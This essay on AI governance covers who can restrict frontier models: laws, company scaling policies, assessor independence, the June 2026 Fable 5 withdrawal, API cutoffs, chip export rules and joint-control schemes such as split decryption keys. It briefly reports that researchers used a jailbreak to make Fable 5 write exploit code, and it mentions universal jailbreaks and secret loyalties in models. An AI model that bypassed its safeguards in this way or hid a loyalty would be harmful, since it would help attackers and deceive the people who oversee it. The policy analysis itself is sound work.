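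California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, but no official has to approve the framework or the model. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

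The state can also go to court. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Although a judge might eventually order changes, the suit came only after the incidents.

The American government's framework of June 2026 is voluntary, and the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. If a company agrees, officials can see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework gives officials only the power to be informed, but they have had more influence in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De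 Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

Neither the EU nor California nor the federal framework legally requires a second approval before a company trains or releases a frontier model. Governments can sometimes stop a company anyway, but a developer cannot predict when they will, and the public cannot rely on them to.

### A pause rule that its author could change

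Without a legal requirement, the main limits on a company are the ones it sets for itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

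In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system, and that its current policy specified which abilities would trigger the fourth level. But it had not published the more detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

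Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping would help no one if competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, while careful ones lost influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. In 2023 it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but too few had. The company kept a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

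This argument has some force, because a pause by one of several close competitors might gain the world very little time. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Its promise was meant to hold even when stopping became expensive, and that expense was part of the reason Anthropic withdrew it. The company may have been right to change its mind, but the rule restrained it only for as long as it agreed with the rule.

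Critics went further in November 2026, shortly before the planned share sale, when they signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

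Anthropic's filing supports part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit assessors but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Outsiders therefore should not rely on a company's own policy to stop it, though none of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which have mostly promised no more.

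California's law makes such policies a little more binding by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. But a developer can change its framework, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore rewrite a limit and complete a three-week training run before publishing the change or explaining it.

A stronger rule would require the company to announce any loosening of the rule in advance, for example 90 days before it took effect. An executive could not then remove the limit and start the run the next day, and directors, journalists and officials would have time to object. Loosening could also require the consent of the trust or an outside body, while the company could still tighten the rule immediately.

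Giving a body a veto over changes to the rule would make mistakes in the rule last longer. Anthropic found some of its original requirements too rigid, and such a body might insist on keeping a test that no longer measured anything useful. It could be required to publish its reasons for refusing a change and to reconsider within a fixed time. It would still have more power than the trust had over the promise to pause.

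### Who appoints and pays the keyholder

A body with the legal power to stop a company may still be unable to use it effectively if it depends on the people it oversees. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the employees wanted him back and threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board could not run OpenAI without them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

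Assessors have less protection than directors, because companies choose their own assessors. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say on so much of the investigation. Hill said that if AI companies pick the assessors, limit what they see and are free to ignore them, the result looks a lot like an internal compliance department.

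Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a further problem. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But when it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

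Refusing payment helps but does not make an assessor fully independent. METR is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw that access and invite another assessor, leaving METR with much less to assess.

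There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

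Frontier developers could likewise pay into a fund that assigned their assessors. This would be harder in AI, because only a handful of groups can do the work and there may be only a few companies to assign them to. Companies also worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal in the October negotiations would have barred anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. A fund could address this concern by assigning assessors to one company at a time for a year or two, with a gap before the next assignment.

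Fixed terms would also address a weakness of bank supervision, whose examiners have often been criticized for growing too close to the banks. Hill acknowledged that this supervision has failed to prevent major collapses. Even a well-protected assessor could only report unless a law or contract gave it a veto. If it had a veto, the developer would need a way to appeal to someone other than its own board.

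## Who can change the terms of access

Outside assessors can rarely stop a company from releasing a model. The company itself can withdraw a model within minutes, and a government can order it to do so. Customers usually have no say, even if their businesses depend on the model.

### How a provider cuts off access

Most customers use frontier models over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. The developer gives each API customer a secret code, called a key. Every request contains this key and the name of a model. Before running the model, the developer's software checks that the key is valid, that the account may use that model and that the customer has not reached a spending limit. If any check fails, the customer gets an error message.

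Someone at the developer can end a customer's access just by changing the account's permissions. The developer can also remove the model for everyone, or keep it running but block certain kinds of request. Customers have no copy of the weights to use instead.

A provider can change the price just as easily, unless a contract fixes it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the model at $30 per million output tokens. At that price, a company whose software produces 10 billion output tokens a month would pay $300,000 a month. If OpenAI doubled the price, the company would have to pay another $300,000 a month or adapt its software to a different model.

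Many customers buy access through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The developer or the cloud provider can then stop the service alone, and so can any government that can give orders to either of them.

A developer can block a country by checking where requests appear to come from and where customers pay their bills, though some customers will get round this through an intermediary elsewhere. Blocking people by nationality is much harder because requests don't show the user's nationality. Because of this difficulty, an American order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown in June 2026.

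### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the American government has not published the rules of its de facto licensing system. The system took shape over a few weeks. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary framework. The order did not define "covered frontier model" and called for classified tests to decide which models qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within a week, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

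On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Since it could not check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

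Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute that evening. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. At 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, he got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. It had never sent one this broad. The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over a network is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department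 control remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

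Anthropic later gave a less reassuring account. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June that, according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found the technique and in one case had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had since added a safeguard that blocks such requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after its withdrawal. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on procedures for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back.

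At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed that no other department had needed to approve the letter. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but not letters of this kind (S&P Global, 2026). So Commerce could shut off the models on its own, while an ordinary application to restore someone's access would have gone to those three departments as well.

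### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration reportedly approved these customers case by case and wanted time for intelligence agencies to look for threats. The government cleared a general release on 8 July.

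OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it would have found it difficult to refuse. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

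Choosing who gets early access is also a form of power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who secretly lets his own party, but not the opposing party, use a new model before an election. A published list of approved organisations would make this much harder to hide.

### Safety or leverage

If someone finds that a model helps users break into hospitals' computers, the developer should be able to withdraw it that day. The withdrawal should end once the developer has fixed the problem, and officials should treat a rival's model the same way if it has the same fault. A party that uses withdrawal as leverage wants something else, such as a better contract or a political concession, and restores access when it gets what it wants.

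The June order seems to have had mixed motives. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, which fits a genuine security concern. But officials didn't restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, and they obtained commitments covering future models. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

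The order also affected people with no part in the dispute. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exception for British nationals and companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House refused, and that an official called the idea "completely illogical".

### When companies cut each other off

In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's API access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry and improved safety. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic promised to keep some access open for safety testing and performance comparisons.

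That exception matters because laboratories can't check each other's systems for secret loyalties without access to them. But Anthropic decided whether OpenAI had broken the terms and how much testing to allow. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassing results could use the same power to shut out a critical tester.

OpenAI later took similar action against Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November, about 75 days later, and would not supply its next model, Astra. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's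 output.

OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. Cursor, now called Grok Build, also got access to Astra. The threat of withdrawal seems to have helped OpenAI get better terms, though suppliers often enforce contracts this way and Cursor had months to prepare.

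### Renting chips across borders

Governments can also change who may use the chips. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from freely buying the most advanced ones, but those companies could rent computing power in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was not an export.

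A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes.

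An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the limit is far below what a company would need to train a frontier model. Companies cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked data centres, because the rule counts all of those chips together.

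The rule can also affect chips that a foreign data centre already owns. If the centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a restricted company, it needs American approval (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The American government claims the power to block business between a data centre in one foreign country and a customer in another.

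The same rule removed an earlier control on model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had created in January 2025 for certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, that control did not cover open models or closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the wider rule containing the control, so removing it had little immediate effect.

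It is still a strange choice for a government worried about foreign access. A transfer of weights is irreversible, unlike access to a hosted model, so the case for a published licence requirement is stronger. The department might send another private letter to stop a transfer, but only if it heard about the transfer in time.

### Reasons for keeping discretion

Developers want to be free to restrict access quickly because their safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which would bypass a model's protections very broadly. If it then had to give 30 days' notice before restricting the model, attackers could use the jailbreak throughout that period. Detailed public rules about what triggers a restriction would also help people stay just within them. A developer may also need to cut off a customer that is training a competing model on its model's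 answers.

Officials may have secret intelligence about how an enemy plans to use a model, and models' abilities change faster than Congress can write laws. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mayer Brown notes that the department used the tools it had and could still publish narrower controls once it knows which technical features to target.

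These are good reasons to let one party suspend access for a few days, but much weaker reasons to let that party decide how long the suspension lasts and what the developer must do to end it.

### Rules that would bind the party in control

| Design | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Customers; also developers, if it binds the government | Courts, under a contract or law | Some AI contracts and the November chip rule |
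| Published criteria | Developers and their customers | Courts, if the criteria are law | The chip rule, but not the American framework for models |
| Appeal | Whoever has lost access | A court or arbitrator | Ordinary lawsuits over AI; no special body |
| Short emergency power, then joint approval | Customers and developers | Courts or a legislature | Proposed for AI; sanctions law has similar reporting duties |
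| Escrow of weights | Customers whose developer fails or leaves | The holder of the copy, under a contract | Common for ordinary software, apparently not for frontier models |
| Several suppliers | The customer that arranges them | Nobody | Common among companies that use AI |

Advance notice helps customers most when a provider withdraws access for commercial reasons. It gave Cursor's users time to move, but OpenAI could still withhold its newest model, and older AI models soon lose much of their value. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

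Any notice rule needs an exception for dangerous models, and a provider could misuse that exception by describing a commercial decision as a safety measure. One answer is to let the provider act immediately but make it compensate its customers if a reviewer later finds no real danger. The compensation should be modest, or providers might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model.

Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for the government to publish which abilities trigger a review and how serious a fault must be to count as an emergency. Under such criteria, officials in June would have had to decide whether finding minor, known flaws was serious enough, and then ask the same question about GPT-5.5. The tests themselves could stay secret if, as Tech Policy Press suggests, the government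 paired them with a public measure that developers could use to see whether they would face a review.

An appeal is useful only if it is fast. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its models back in less time than many courts take to hear a case. It also had a reason not to sue, because it would need the department's goodwill for its next model. Customers should therefore be able to appeal too, and a judge should have to rule, at least provisionally, within days.

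The Atlantic Council would let the government suspend a widely used model on its own, but only after making a written finding of broad, continuing harm. Officials would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

That limit would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because it returned after nineteen days. A seven-day limit would have required two renewals, on 19 and 26 June. If three of five keyholders had to approve each renewal, the government would have needed to persuade people outside the Commerce Department within a week. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would also stop officials from repeatedly declaring the same emergency.

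The keyholders would have to be separate from the department. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau enforce restrictions only after a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. This would improve the evidence, but the centre is also part of the Commerce Department, so a determined secretary could pressure both. A court, or a board whose members the secretary cannot dismiss, would be a better second party.

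Developers could accept a similar rule in their contracts. A developer could suspend a hospital group's access immediately for safety reasons, but would need an independent arbitrator's agreement to make the suspension permanent. The developer should still be free to retire an old model for everyone after proper notice, since few companies would agree to run one indefinitely at a loss.

Escrow means leaving something with a neutral party, which releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Companies that buy important software sometimes have its source code held this way in case the seller goes bankrupt. An AI developer could leave an encrypted copy of its model's weights on similar terms, and the customer could run the model if the developer shut down or ended the service without a valid reason.

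Escrow is riskier for a frontier model than for ordinary software, because it adds another copy of the weights that someone could steal. Keeping that copy in sealed hardware with a revocable key would reduce the risk. The customer would also need enough chips and skilled staff to run the model. Escrow could let a customer keep using a model that was withdrawn for good reason, so the contract should forbid release while a safety suspension is in force. It would offer little protection against a government, which could also tell the escrow holder to withhold the weights.

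Using several suppliers is simpler and already works. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI served only 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. A customer still has to test its software with each model in advance, or it may not discover that the replacement doesn't work until a supplier cuts off its access.

Suppliers in the same country can all be restricted by one government. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent chance that one government restricts both raises the figure to about 2.2 per cent. On 26 June 2026 the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 because of decisions by the same government, although older models from both companies still worked. A British hospital that wanted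 protection from US government restrictions would need a supplier outside American control, or a model it had already downloaded.

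## Joint control by rival developers or several states

A hospital that fears losing access to a model can sign up with a second supplier. A rival developer or an allied government may also be able to bargain for a share of control over the system itself, usually in exchange for some control over its own.

### Two developers that can stop each other

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a simple bargain of this kind. The Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology, and Beta does the same in return. In the most basic version, a system starts only after people at both institutes have entered their passwords. The institutes could also use multi-party computation or split a trained model between them.

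Developers race partly because whoever finishes first decides how people use the technology. A developer that will have a say even if a rival finishes first has less reason to hurry. Each developer might also accept some risk to the public to further its own aims, but it has little reason to accept a risk that benefits only its rival.

Suppose both developers could release the same model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether it is harmful. If they act separately, at least one will release a harmful model 19 per cent of the time. Requiring both to approve every release reduces this to 1 per cent, but raises the chance of blocking a useful model from 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

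Beta may also veto Alpha's release in bad faith, because Beta profits when Alpha's product is late. Alpha can retaliate by vetoing Beta's next release, but this threat is weak if Beta is a year behind and has nothing to release. To limit this abuse, the veto could be restricted to a short list of dangers and lapse after a few weeks unless an independent arbitrator upheld it. Critch and Krueger warn that a shared system would not be worth sharing if the parties shut it down too often. They also suggest that the developer more likely to win a race could have slightly more influence over a joint project, which might persuade that developer to join.

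The opposite danger is collusion. Companies that meet to approve each other's releases could also agree to keep a third company out of the market, so the arrangement may conflict with antitrust law. Each would also depend on the other, so if Beta went bankrupt, Alpha might be unable to start its own system.

The closest known case to joint control by rival developers is the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI, which Microsoft was able to bypass because it already had the model on its servers. Mutual control works only if each developer lacks something the other holds, such as a share of a decryption key. An agreement between two developers, even if it worked perfectly, would not stop a third from acting alone.

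### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Governments can bind every developer on their territory. The most concrete plan for several governments to do this together is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is tentative, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

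Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip industry. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

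Members would also agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The plan's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, about twice the largest run known in mid-2026, and lets the project approve exceptions. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

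The model for this kind of joint control is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes to come from other members, so they could not pass without some European votes.

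Intelsat's voting rules limited European vetoes. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, and the system reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

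The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent. Forethought's plan includes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This part of the precedent may not carry over, because AGI, unlike satellites, might free the United States from needing its partners, and the country could then refuse to renegotiate.

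### Who could decide what

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, which determines votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Any four founders, such as the four chip-supplying countries, could therefore block a major decision, and the Five Eyes would need the support of at least one of those four to pass one. The United States could also block any major decision alone, because everyone else combined has only 48 per cent of the votes.

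Major decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model and setting the basic goals of its training, but not starting a larger training run. The project would follow a scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and this policy could limit large runs. If the policy did not mention a run, the United States could apparently order it without any ally's consent.

The two-thirds vote is also weaker than it looks. Companies can buy equity but get no votes, so the American share of the votes would depend on who had bought the rest of the equity.

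| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Further votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7%, or nearly all that the other founders hold |
| All but the 23% for sale (unsold, or sold to companies) | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, only the rule about six founders would restrain the United States, and the draft treaty omits that rule. Under the draft, the United States could start with enough votes to amend the treaty alone, and would lose that power only as other countries bought in. Any real treaty would need to restore the rule.

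The rule would still depend on whether the founders could refuse. Several of them rely on American troops for their defence, and a US president who needed five more approvals could use that to pressure them.

### What the divided key protects

Forethought wants the project to encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders must combine their shares to decrypt them. This conflicts with the voting rule, which lets the United States veto a release, because any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model without it. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States.

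American negotiators would probably object. The project could instead use a key with two halves, give one half to the United States and split the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five could recover it. The United States and its allies would then need each other to use the key, much as they did to make Intelsat's important decisions.

Either key protects a stored model but not a running one, and half the project's data centres would be on American soil. Suppose six founders approve a new model and it starts running in one of the American data centres. If the president then sent soldiers to seize the building, they would not need anyone's share of the key, because the machines would already have used it. Sealed hardware might hide the weights for a while, but probably not from a government with months to work.

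The plan would give leaders of all the founding countries access to off-switches for this situation, but they would have to use them before the soldiers cut the building's connections. It would be safer to make the machines stop unless the founders keep renewing permission, as licensed chips would. With weekly renewals, the United States could run the model for at most a week unless it broke the hardware. However, if it could read the weights, it could copy them to machines outside the project in less than half an hour.

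The six-founder key would still be useful after a seizure if the allies kept the encrypted file on their own territory, because the other eight could open it and run the model in their half of the data centres. The United States would gain the model but not sole control of it, and this prospect might deter a seizure better than the switches would. The two-part key would remove this protection, since the allies could not open the file without the American half. The founders would therefore have to choose between giving the United States a cryptographic veto and keeping a way to respond if it broke the agreement. Responding would also be dangerous, because it would leave two hostile groups of countries racing with the same model.

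The switches could also cause wrongful shutdowns in normal times. If any founder could use them alone, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 37 per cent. Critch and Krueger say that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions should have the power to threaten a shutdown, and that others should probably be able to revoke that power. One founder might be allowed to order a short pause, with four needed to extend it, since four can already block a major decision.

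Spreading the data centres across countries also gives thieves more places to try. If the sites in each of nine countries had an independent 2 per cent chance of a successful theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 17 per cent.

The draft treaty would also require the project to test its models extensively for the risk of losing control and to protect them against state hackers. The project's rules for a model's behaviour should also prevent loyalty to any one country or person. This last condition would be hard to check, because standard tests may miss a secret loyalty and the contractor doing the training would probably be American. The other founders would need their own engineers inside the contractor, with access to its training data and code.

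### Sharing inspections or chips instead

States can share control over AI without developing it together. Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, set out four institutions in a 2025 paper. In the first, each country's own regulator would approve large training runs and releases. The second, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national regulatory systems. Under the third, an agreement on chips, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. Only the fourth would develop AI jointly, through a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and including its allies, that would carry out frontier training.

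Another option relies on the proposed FlexHEG chips, which would contain a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie distinguish two uses. States could use the chips to prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement, or they could have the chips enforce shared rules automatically and change those rules through signed updates. An agreement could cover a few high-risk data centres or nearly all the chips that matter for AI.

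| Arrangement | What the states share | Who could still act alone |
|---|---|---|
| National approval of large runs | Nothing | Each government |
| International inspection agency | Information | Each government, though others might find out |
| Agreement on chip imports | Control over who can buy chips | A state that makes its own chips or has enough already |
| Joint allied project | One AI system | Depends on the voting rules and on who hosts the machines |
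| FlexHEG chips that prove compliance | Evidence about computing | Each government, though others might find out |
| FlexHEG chips that enforce rules | The rules themselves | A state with other chips, or one that breaks the protection |

These arrangements can support each other. Forethought's project would be safer if its American data centres used chips that enforced the founders' rules. The chips in a seized site would keep enforcing those rules, at least until American engineers defeated the hardware, and the site would stop running when its next required update failed to arrive. If updates were due every three months, the site could run for almost three months after being seized, so the founders would also want short licences.

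The chip-supplying countries already have some leverage without any new hardware. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold the machines and parts that chipmakers need unless the United States agreed to share control. The threat could work while the United States still needed more chips. It would be a poor response to a seizure, because the computers already in the building would keep running.

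### The case against a joint monopoly

Forethought proposes a joint project mainly because a monopoly would give its members time. With no close competitor, they could pause for a few months at a dangerous point. But nobody outside the monopoly would have a comparable system, whereas several developers with similar models can each help to expose or resist abuse by another. Nine leaders who agreed with each other, or one who dominated the rest, would face less resistance than any company does now. Forethought lists this concentration of power among its main doubts, and is not confident that its plan is better than well-regulated private development.

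Delay is another problem. Even Intelsat's quick first agreement took about two years to negotiate, and the permanent one took about four years from the start of its own talks. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so a similar negotiation that began today might well finish too late. The project could also become bureaucratic and fall behind countries outside it. The larger training runs that Forethought proposes are meant to prevent that, but they would bring AGI closer. The author would accept this in return for more control over when to stop.

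The plan's founding members have only about 9 per cent of the world's population, and Forethought admits that this is unjust to most of the rest. China could join only as an ordinary member, with no vote among the founders. Even if it bought the full 23 per cent of equity on offer, it could not block a major decision by itself. It would also have to give up independent frontier training while the United States held a majority. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but that seems a small concession compared with what China would give up.

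If China stayed out, the project would have a serious rival and would lose some of the time to pause that its monopoly was supposed to provide. Adding China as a founder would help, but Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse. A project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to reach a stalemate.

### The Security Council meeting

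The United Nations Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 at a meeting convened by France, which held the Council's presidency that month (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the United Nations and create a global system of governance.

The heads of the leading laboratories also asked for international rules. Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He wanted common standards for measuring model capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models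 and check each other's claims. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a shared definition of an AI incident.

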